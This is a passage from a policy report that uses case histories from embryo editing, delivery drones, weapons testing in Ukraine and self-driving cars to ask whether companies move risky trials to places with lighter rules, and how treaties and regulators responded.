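In June 2025, He Jiankui wrote that he planned to move to Austin, Texas, and continue his research on embryo editing there, according to Alexander and Swetlitz. A month earlier, his partner at the time, the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie, had written that China would not let him leave the country, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. If she was right, China was preventing him from relocating by controlling his travel, which is much more direct than a rule about experiments abroad.

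### The embryo-editing startups

Several American startups took an interest in heritable editing in 2025, and some considered working abroad. There are no reports that any of them has started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, came closest to publicly planning to relocate. Alexander and Swetlitz reported that its business plans included human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it might avoid American rules. They could not tell whether this meant editing adults, the company's original aim, or embryos. Undark reports that the chief executive, Chase Denecke, suggested in an interview running trials on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone known for its loose regulation of clinical studies. The evidence that the company meant to edit embryos in Honduras is therefore weak.

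Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025 because it ran out of money. Denecke told WIRED in *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* that the company had promising laboratory results but could not interest enough investors.

Manhattan Genomics, which Tie founded in New York with the biologist Eriona Hysolli, took a more open approach. Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted the company to do this work "in the light, with transparency". On its website, the company called for changing the budget provision that blocks American trials. It closed after about four months because the founders fell out. Hysolli blamed a separate company of the same name that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, while Tie said Hysolli had known about it from the start. Companies often register in the Cayman Islands for financial reasons, and neither founder described any plan to run tests there.

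Preventive has more money than either. It launched with $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Undark cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it wants to find out whether doctors can use embryo editing safely.

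Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026 and promised that it would "operate exclusively in the United States". A photograph in Stein (2026), *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, shows that the company was testing its technique on cells in New York by September. Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to treatments that the FDA has not approved. The Center for Genetics and Society describes this as a way around the federal restrictions. If this approach worked, a company could find lighter rules in another state without leaving the country, but federal law might still override them.

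Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics closed because of money and a quarrel, and no regulator forced either to stop. Strict laws may have put off some investors, but neither company gave that as its reason. Their closures are therefore poor evidence that the rules worked.

The lack of trials abroad is also hard to interpret because embryo editing may not be ready. At a conference in California in June 2025, the biotech founder Max Berry said that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. But three scientific and industry societies estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. A 2026 laboratory study corrected harmful variants in human embryos fairly efficiently, but the researchers called medical use "premature", according to a news item that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Companies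 with nothing ready to test have little reason to move yet, so a better technique could make relocation more common even if no country changed its law.

### What case histories can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. Zhang's case shows that a doctor can cross a border to carry out a procedure his home country blocks. The Greek trial shows that a company can do something similar even when both countries belong to the same treaty. He Jiankui's experiment shows that forbidden tests can also happen in countries that are not permissive.

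These cases don't show how often developers move. The four startups are not a random sample of companies facing strict rules, since reporters pay most attention to companies with striking plans. Two of the four also closed before they had anything to try on people. Even in a random sample, zero trials abroad out of four would be compatible with a true relocation rate as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

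The known cases are also unrepresentative because a doctor who tried a similar procedure and failed would have had little reason to tell anyone. Zhang's team announced its success, and a journalist found out about He's experiment. Cases in which a strict rule worked are also hard to see, because a doctor who reads the law and decides against the procedure leaves no record.

Motives are uncertain even in the detailed cases. Zhang mentioned the lack of rules, but he already had two clinics in Mexico. The Spanish team needed a partner with the right skills as well as a willing regulator. To estimate how often lighter rules cause people to move their work abroad, a researcher would need a list of everyone who was refused or faced a long delay at home, including those who waited, complied or gave up. Nobody has compiled such a list for embryo procedures.

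## Case histories from civilian and military drones

Amazon told the United States Senate why it was flying its delivery drones in other countries, and its account can be compared with official records. The drone trials are therefore better evidence of how rules affect the choice of country than embryo procedures taken abroad, where doctors rarely explain their reasons in full.

### Who controls the air above a country

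The main treaty on civil aviation, the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), has 193 parties. Under Article 8, nobody may fly a pilotless aircraft over a party's territory without that state's special permission, and the flight must follow the terms of that permission. Each party must also make sure that pilotless aircraft do not endanger civil aircraft in shared airspace.

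The Chicago Convention lets each country decide whether to allow a drone trial in its airspace but gives little guidance on how to decide. An American company that wants to fly a drone within Canada needs Canada's permission, and Article 8 gives the United States no role in that decision. The article protects other aircraft but sets no safety standard for people on the ground. International aviation standards mostly concern flights between countries, so each government writes its own rules for local trials. Since nearly every country is already a party to the convention, persuading more to join would not close this gap.

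The convention does not apply to military, customs and police aircraft, except that they may not fly over another state without its consent.

### Amazon's flights in Canada and Britain

In early 2014 Amazon began asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, for permission to fly delivery drones outdoors. It was already flying them inside a building in Seattle but wanted to test them in wind and rain. In July it applied to fly near Seattle, and by December it was still waiting. Paul Misener, the company's vice president for global public policy, then wrote to the agency that without approval Amazon would have to "continue expanding" its drone research abroad, according to Fortune's *Upset with regulations, Amazon warns it could move drone tests abroad* (2014). He added that Amazon would rather test in the United States.

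On 19 March 2015, the FAA gave Amazon permission to test one model of drone. Five days later, Misener complained to a Senate subcommittee that this had taken over half a year, while no other country had made Amazon wait more than one or two months (*Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2015). The American terms were also stricter, because regulators in Britain and elsewhere had approved a whole category of drone, which let Amazon change a design without applying again. By the time the FAA's permission arrived, Amazon had stopped testing the approved model and was flying newer ones abroad. If a regulator had to approve each version of an AI system separately, its approvals could also arrive too late, because developers update their systems often.

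Misener named Britain but not the other countries. The Guardian reported that month on a site in British Columbia, Canada, about 600 metres from the American border. Weather and terrain would have been much the same on the other side, so they do not easily explain the move.

Amazon wanted looser American rules, so it had a reason to exaggerate the delay. An FAA document shows that the agency had asked Amazon for more information and that the company replied on 7 December 2014, so Amazon probably caused some of the delay itself. According to IPWatchdog's *Senate hearing on drones seeks to balance safety issues and commercial opportunities* (2015), an FAA official told the same Senate hearing that six American drone test sites were fully operational. A government auditor said that communication between the agency and the sites had been poor but was improving. Amazon could perhaps have used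 one of these sites, though it wanted to fly near its own engineers.

In April 2015 the FAA let Amazon fly newer designs too, but the company kept testing in Britain, where the rules allowed more. A US rule issued in June 2016 required commercial drones to stay within the operator's sight. The next month, Amazon announced that British regulators would let it test flights beyond the operator's sight, one person operating several drones, and sensors for avoiding obstacles (Amazon's *New Programme Will Explore the Safe Use of Drones for Delivery* (2016)). That December, Amazon made its first delivery to a customer, near Cambridge.

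American rules were therefore very probably a main reason Amazon flew its drones outdoors abroad. The company said so at the time, the dates fit, and it continued in Britain with flights that the American rule did not allow. But Amazon moved only part of the work, keeping its indoor laboratory in Seattle. Amazon also said in 2016 that it had already been investing in drone research in Britain, so it did not have to build a team there from scratch.

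Amazon's case easily meets the relocation condition. Relocating saved the company months of waiting, drones are cheap to ship, and the FAA did not penalise companies for flying elsewhere.

Whether Canada and Britain were testing havens depends on how closely officials supervised the tests. Misener described the foreign approvals as "minimal", which he attributed to the small drones and fairly rural sites. Britain was more permissive than the United States, but its officials approved the 2016 trials and kept some oversight of them. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the aviation regulator's policy director said the results would "help inform our policy".

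### Google's flights in Australia

Google revealed in August 2014 that its drone project, Project Wing, had been delivering small packages to farms in Queensland, Australia. The BBC reported that Google had chosen the country for what it called "progressive" drone rules. Australia had adopted national drone rules in 2002, well before most countries. As with Amazon, a company statement supports the claim that rules influenced the choice, but Google did not say that American officials had refused or delayed a particular test.

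Wing, which became a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet, later ran an 18-month trial in Canberra. In April 2019 Australia's aviation regulator approved regular deliveries of food and non-prescription medicines in the north of the city, according to Australian Aviation's *Google offshoot wins drone delivery approval in US*. The trial also affected neighbours who, unlike the customers placing orders, had not chosen to take part. Some residents of Bonython, a suburb where Wing had tested, complained about the noise, and the territory's legislature held an inquiry.

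### Zipline in Rwanda

Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in October 2016. Hospitals placed orders, workers at a distribution centre loaded the blood onto small fixed-wing drones, and the drones dropped it by parachute near the hospitals.

Zipline had several reasons to start in Rwanda. American rules at the time did not allow routine deliveries beyond the operator's sight, which Zipline's service required. Rwanda also had a greater need for the service, because its mountain roads were slow and its hospitals could not keep every blood type in stock. The country's national blood service gave Zipline a single large customer. In 2016, the company was also planning trials in the United States, its home country.

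The Rwandan government issued drone regulations in April 2016, before Zipline's drone service began. The country's civil aviation authority had to authorise the flights, and Zipline coordinated them with air traffic controllers. In 2018 Rwanda adopted new rules that specify how safe a drone mission must be and let the operator propose how to meet that standard. Such rules don't require particular equipment, but officials need enough expertise to judge an operator's evidence that a mission is safe enough. The government was also Zipline's customer, so it had an interest in the success of a project it was responsible for supervising.

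The best-known evaluation is by Nisingizwe and colleagues, published in The Lancet Global Health in 2022. They studied 12,733 blood orders that drones delivered between March 2017 and December 2019, 43% of which were emergencies. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, which was 79 minutes faster than the estimated driving time and 98 minutes faster than the time in government records. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending mainly on distance and road quality.

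After the drones arrived, the amount of blood that expired also fell by about seven units a month, a 67% reduction after a year. Hospitals that can get blood quickly need to keep less of it on their shelves, where rarer types may go unused, but other improvements in how hospitals managed blood may explain part of the drop. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died, or whether the same money would have done more good elsewhere in the health system.

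### The argument over Africa as a test site

Critics argue that foreign technology companies use African countries as laboratories, where they can try risky systems with less scrutiny and then take the experience and most of the profits home. The researcher Mirca Madianou argued more broadly in *Technocolonialism* (2019) that companies can try new technology on refugees and other people who receive aid, who have little power to refuse it.

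Some of the criticism came from African professionals. In December 2018 the Ghana Medical Association called on its government to suspend a planned contract with Zipline because it thought basic health care needed the money more. This objection would apply even if the drones were completely safe.

Rwanda's defenders reply that the government wanted the service, paid for it and could have ended it. Its hospitals got blood faster, so the benefits did not all go to California. Zipline also stayed in Rwanda after it could fly at home, which a company that needed only a test site would have had little reason to do. The FAA let Zipline deliver medical supplies in North Carolina in 2020, yet in 2022 Rwanda and Zipline agreed to expand the Rwandan service until 2029. Amazon's British project fits the critics' description better. WIRED reported in 2021 that more than 100 people had lost their jobs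 there, and Amazon started regular drone deliveries the next year in California and Texas.

The reply is weaker on consent. Rwanda's government tolerates little public opposition, so its approval does not show that people living under the flight paths agreed. A similar trial in a freer country might have drawn complaints like those in Canberra. On the evidence so far, Rwanda benefited from the trial, but this does not show that other African countries would benefit from hosting riskier trials.

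### Whether foreign flights changed American rules

In April 2019 Wing became the first drone delivery company to receive an American air carrier certificate, which let it charge for deliveries. The FAA (2019) based its decision on the company's safety data and on "thousands of safe flights conducted in Australia". Wing (2019) reported more than 70,000 test flights and more than 3,000 deliveries to Australian customers. It also gave the FAA data indicating that its drones were less dangerous to pedestrians than a car making the same trip.

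The FAA thus accepted foreign results, as the Spanish team behind the Greek mitochondrial trial had hoped its own regulator would. Foreign flights can make a decision at home safer if there are enough of them. Even if none of Wing's 70,000 flights had seriously injured anyone, the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as one in about 23,000 flights, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that made a million flights a year could seriously injure more than 40 people annually. The figure would also apply only to similar aircraft in similar conditions.

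The certificate covered one company. There is much less evidence that foreign data shaped the proposed general American rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. Companies have so far needed individual permissions for such flights, a system that DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions". The FAA proposed the replacement rule in August 2025 because a 2024 law required it to. Companies with experience abroad may have influenced the details, but the agency's summary gives only domestic reasons, such as a predictable way to get approval for package delivery.

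*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. One of the main disputes is how drones and small piloted aircraft should avoid each other. The proposal would in some cases require a pilot to give way to a drone if the pilot's aircraft does not broadcast its position. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January, and a government audit later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance. Drone flights in Rwanda offer limited help with this problem because far fewer small private aircraft fly there than in the United States.

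This history does not fit the theory of a race to the bottom well. Misener warned senators in 2015 that the United States was falling behind, which is the kind of pressure the theory predicts. The FAA made exceptions for individual companies, but more than eleven years later it still had no general rule allowing the flights he wanted. Losing some test flights was apparently not enough to make the government hurry.

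### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person making each decision. No treaty specifically governs such weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them, including the rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians.

Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026)). The United States preferred voluntary standards,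 and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate" instead. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

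Even a binding text could leave large gaps. The convention consists of a general treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could therefore help weaken a protocol during drafting and then decline to join. Some observers want to negotiate outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto. That would allow stricter rules, but the main arms producers would probably stay out.

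A new protocol might also miss some kinds of testing. If it restricted only the use of autonomous weapons, it would cover a trial in combat, where an army uses the weapon, but a company could still test the same weapon on an empty firing range.

### Ukraine's offer to foreign companies

In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation that supports defence technology, launched a programme called "Test in Ukraine". A foreign company applies, sends its equipment and teaches Ukrainian troops to use it, sometimes online. The troops then try it, at the front if they think it is suitable, and report how it performed. Ukraine asked for AI-guided systems, ground robots and defences against drones, among other things.

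Public information about the participants is patchy, but foreign companies were learning from the war well before the programme began. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Skydio, a Californian company whose early surveillance drones had struggled with Russian jamming, had sent staff to Ukraine 17 times to gather advice for a new model. Another American company, Shield AI, tried a surveillance drone there in 2024. The German company Helsing has supplied Ukraine with AI-equipped attack drones. Some of this was ordinary arms sales, but it is hard to distinguish a sale from a test when the manufacturer uses the buyer's reports to develop the next version.

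These companies went to Ukraine mainly because no peacetime test can reproduce an enemy that is trying to defeat the equipment. Lighter rules may have played a smaller part, since most countries tightly restrict the jamming of radio and satellite signals, which makes realistic tests harder at home. But a foreign company would still have wanted combat experience even if its home country had lifted those restrictions. Ukraine therefore does not meet the definition of a testing haven, even though the trials there are far more dangerous than any delivery flight.

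Oversight comes from several places. Brave1 screens the applications, and Ukrainian commanders decide whether and how to use the equipment. The company's home government can usually refuse an export licence. Ukraine is also a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. An unreliable weapon can still pass this legal review.

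Ukraine's armed forces have good reason to keep the results secret from Russia, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing how often a weapon failed or whether it harmed civilians. The armed forces also badly need new weapons to work, whereas Australia's aviation regulator could examine Wing's flights without a stake in the company's success.

### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

| Trial | Who faces the risk | Who agreed |
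|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Britain | People near the test sites | British regulators |
| Wing in Canberra | Customers and their neighbours | The Australian regulator and the customers |
| Zipline in Rwanda | People under the flight paths; patients if a delivery fails | The Rwandan government, which was also the customer |
| Foreign weapons in Ukraine | Ukrainian soldiers, civilians near the fighting and Russian forces | The Ukrainian government and army |

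In all four cases a government agreed on behalf of people who had little individual choice. This matters much more in Ukraine because the risk is greater. A delivery drone can hurt someone if it fails, but a weapon is meant to kill and can kill the wrong person if it malfunctions.

Ukraine has a stronger reason than the other hosts to accept the danger of testing, because Ukrainians would also die for lack of better weapons. But many of its soldiers are conscripts, who cannot easily refuse equipment they distrust. Russian soldiers have not agreed to the testing, though the laws of war already allow Ukraine to attack them with lawful weapons. Civilians are the hardest case, especially those under Russian occupation. Ukraine's government claims to represent them, but they have no practical way to object and often cannot leave.

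The foreign companies bear little of the physical risk and gain a product they can advertise as proven in combat. If they sell it to other armies, people in later wars may face a weapon improved in Ukraine, even though their own governments had no part in Ukraine's decision to host the trials.

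## Case histories from self-driving cars

The aviation treaty lets each country decide whether a drone may fly in its airspace. The road traffic treaties are stricter in one respect, because they require every vehicle to have a driver. Membership in the road traffic treaties explains little about where companies tested driverless cars, although the cars should have appeared first in countries outside those treaties if treaty gaps attracted risky tests. The best-documented move to lighter rules was between two American states.

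### Every vehicle must have a driver

Governments agreed on two treaties called the Convention on Road Traffic, in Geneva in 1949 and in Vienna in 1968, mainly so that people could drive abroad under similar rules. Article 8 of each requires a vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The drafters had ordinary traffic in mind, and the article also covers people guiding animals.

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* lists 91 parties to the 1968 treaty, and the United Nations record for the 1949 treaty lists 103. Many countries belong to both, but several important ones do not.

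| Country | 1949 treaty | 1968 treaty | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1950 | Never signed | Waymo tests in Arizona with nobody at the wheel, from 2017 |
| China | Not a party | Not a party | Paid rides without a driver in Wuhan and Chongqing, from 2022 |
| Britain | Party since 1957 | Signed in 1968, ratified in 2018 | Trials with a safety driver, under a 2015 code; a law on driverless cars in 2024 |
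| Germany | Not a party | Party since 1978 | Driverless vehicles in approved areas, under a 2021 law |
| United Arab Emirates | Party since 2007 | Party since 2007 | Driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi, from 2025 |

The parties have amended the 1968 treaty twice to allow for automation. The first amendment, in force since March 2016, left in place the requirement that a car have a driver, but it accepts systems that influence how the car drives if they meet UN technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off.

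Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland then proposed Article 34 bis to provide more legal certainty, according to a UN Economic and Social Council document (2020). Under the text in the FCDO's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), a vehicle meets the driver requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The article entered into force on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*, a record in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. It applies only within the country whose rules and law the system meets, so permission for a car to drive itself in Germany does not extend to France.

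In 2015, governments proposed changing the driver article of the 1949 treaty as well, but the UN record lists no acceptance. The UK government (2021) saw no need for the change because it considered both treaties already flexible enough for automated vehicles. In its view, Article 34 bis merely clarified the position.

### Did the treaties hold back European trials?

The United States is not a party to the 1968 treaty, but it is a party to the 1949 treaty, which also requires vehicles to have a driver. This weakens the common explanation that Europe started slowly because the 1968 treaty prevented its members from allowing tests that the United States could allow. The American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith concluded in 2012 that automated vehicles were probably legal in the United States, partly because a person able to intervene could count as the driver. European governments could read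 the 1968 treaty in the same way.

In 1995, 17 years after Germany became a party to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a team led by the engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control, with a person ready to take over. A 2017 German law let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an approved system drove, provided they could take over when prompted. A 2021 law allowed vehicles with no driver on board to operate in approved areas under remote supervision. It took effect about a year before the convention's Article 34 bis did.

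China was outside both treaties, yet Baidu did not receive its first permits for paid rides in fully driverless cars until August 2022. Britain ratified the 1968 treaty in 2018 and became more permissive afterwards.

The treaty may still have slowed the sale of automated cars to the public. Carmakers want to know that a product will stay lawful for years, and the fact that governments amended the treaty twice suggests its meaning was in doubt. Those doubts mattered much less for a trial with a trained employee at the wheel. Even after the 2021 law, far fewer driverless cars ran in Germany than in the United States, but the leading developers were American and Chinese, and German law required separate approvals for the vehicle and its operating area. Either fact explains the difference better than the treaty does.

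### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with employees at the wheel. California required a $150 permit for such tests, and 20 companies already had one. Permit holders had to report crashes and, once a year, how often a safety driver had taken over from the software. Uber refused to apply, arguing that its cars were not autonomous under California law because a person had to monitor them constantly. A week later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber sent its cars to Arizona by truck.

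Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber, announcing that "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads" and contrasting this with California's bureaucracy. In 2015 he had ordered state agencies to support self-driving tests. Arizona required no special permit for a car with a safety driver and no reports on how the software performed.

Emails that The Guardian published in 2018 showed that Uber had already been testing in Arizona since August 2016, so the truck was going to an existing site. In March 2017 Uber accepted a California permit and resumed testing in San Francisco. It had left over a rule it could easily have met, and the fee can't have been the reason. Uber may have wanted to avoid publishing its results or conceding that the law applied to it.

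### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

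The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles per hour, according to *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). That was long enough to stop, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

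Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had not allowed its own software to brake hard in an emergency, relying on the operator instead. When Volvo later simulated the crash with the built-in system switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports. The operator was looking at a phone, on which she had been streaming a television programme. Several months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

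The NTSB treated the operator's inattention as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address the complacency that sets in when a machine usually drives well. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of automated vehicle tests.

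Uber suspended its tests everywhere after the crash. Ducey suspended the company's permission to test in Arizona eight days after Herzberg's death, and Uber closed its operation there in May, laying off about 300 people. It resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

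Arizona kept its roads open to other developers. Waymo went on testing near Phoenix and opened a driverless taxi service to the public there in 2020.

Arizona in 2016 is the clearest testing haven among the cases so far. Its rules differed from California's, the cars moved there the day after California revoked their registrations, and federal investigators later found the oversight too weak. The risk also fell on pedestrians who had not agreed to it. No treaty gap was involved, because the United States is a single party to the 1949 treaty. The states could set different rules because Congress and the federal vehicle regulator had left testing to them. The NTSB later urged the regulator to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads.

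Whether the move caused Herzberg's death is much less certain. California issued its permit without an outside check of the software, and Uber had tested in San Francisco under a permit for about a year before the crash, so the same car with the same distracted operator could have killed somebody there.

### Permits kept cars in California, and a ban kept trucks out

Other developers did not follow Uber out of California. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the state the "epicenter" of testing. It counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, and six with a permit to test without one. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) reports that companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a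 driver.

Until 2026 California did not let companies test self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) on its roads. Kodiak, a California truck developer, tested in Texas, and its competitor Aurora began hauling freight there without a driver in 2025. By the time California changed its rules, it had lost "considerable ground" to Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

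The contrast is useful because California regulated both cars and trucks. Few car developers left for long because of its permit system, but its ban sent truck developers elsewhere, much as outright bans displaced more cryptocurrency activity than milder rules did. The comparison is imperfect because car developers also wanted to be near their engineers in Silicon Valley, and Texas has busy freight routes that would have attracted truck developers anyway.

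### Tesla and mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval as its own. This can remove the reason to move a test, since a company needs to satisfy only one regulator. It also lets the company choose which one.

A dispute over diesel cars in Europe shows the risk. In 2016 Germany accused Fiat Chrysler of selling diesel cars that switched off their pollution controls. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the complaint, and Germany could not withdraw Italy's approval. The EU has since given the European Commission power to test cars itself and fine their makers.

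The current case is a Tesla system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026).

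The approval rests partly on a UN regulation for driver assistance that many countries already share. The Dutch authority, RDW, used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law for functions that existing rules do not allow. This article lets one member state approve a new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is at first valid only in that state. Other states may accept it, and the Commission can extend it to the whole EU after a vote by member states. If the Commission refuses, the original approval lapses six months later. RDW notes that Ford used the same route before Tesla, for hands-free motorway driving.

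By late November, 12 of the 27 EU member states had accepted Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 states with 65% of the population. A state that has accepted the system at home will probably vote for it, but it does not have to. Germany's large population makes its vote especially valuable, and its transport minister supported approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Belgium's regions can decide separately, and EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe* reports that the system could be legal in Flanders and illegal in Wallonia.

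Safety campaigners doubted the evidence. The ETSC asked whether anyone had tested the system in other EU countries during the approval process, and whether RDW, the Dutch authority, would publish its data on how well the car detects an inattentive driver. In reply to questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* stated that officials had collected their own data and analysed the company's, and were still monitoring the cars on the road.

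The terms have become stricter since April. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the approved software could exceed a speed limit by up to 50%, and that Tesla has agreed to cut this to 10%. On 2 December, *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reported that the Commission had confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

EU member states have discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two meetings without voting. According to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026), the next meeting has moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote.

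Tesla's choice of the Netherlands is weak evidence of regulatory arbitrage, because its European headquarters are there and the Dutch authority had approved its cars for years. Tesla also waited eighteen months, a long time for a company looking for an easy regulator. But Dutch officials accepted a 50% margin over the speed limit that was dropped after wider scrutiny, so one regulator's approval did not settle whether the terms were safe. The Article 39 procedure gave the other countries time to object before the approval bound them.

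### The UN regulation on automated driving

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have a management system for finding and correcting hazards. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the aim as preventing "fragmented national approaches".

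The rules are not yet in force. The regulation, number 185 in the UN series according to GlobalAutoRegs, belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Those members have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one cannot take effect before the last week of December 2026.

The United States and China are outside the 1958 agreement but belong to a separate one from 1998, for which the forum drafted a parallel text. Members of the 1998 agreement do not have to recognise foreign approvals, and a country that votes for a text only has to consider adopting it. The text took about ten years to finish, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, and it does not set a uniform performance score that every car must reach. Regulators will therefore have to judge the safety cases themselves, and some will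 probably be more demanding than others.

Neither text governs where a company may test a prototype. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, but manufacturers can gather the road evidence in any country that allows it, and miles driven there would count towards approval elsewhere.

### Waymo's freeway pause

In November 2026 Waymo suspended freeway driving across its markets rather than continue where the rules were lighter. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California DMV declared Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order forbids "operating or testing" driverless cars on the state's freeways, as Inquisitr's *Waymo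 suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports.

California's order has no force in other states, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It kept running its city-street service, which provides more than half a million rides a week, and continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

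The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing.

Waymo had more to lose than Uber did in 2016. Its cars share much of their software, so a fault found in California probably existed in Phoenix too. A death on an Arizona freeway during the California ban would have endangered Waymo's permits and reputation everywhere, and the federal regulator can force a recall in all states. In the relocation condition, the expected penalty for continuing elsewhere was high, and the gain was only a few weeks or months of freeway rides. However, the pause outside California is voluntary, and Waymo can end it at any time.

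In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Two days later, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country.

### What regulators knew

Arizona's officials had little information about Uber's cars before the crash. Days after Herzberg's death, The New York Times reported from leaked internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by its safety drivers. Waymo's cars had averaged about 5,600 miles in California, a figure that was public because the state required it. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but a gap that large should have worried a regulator.

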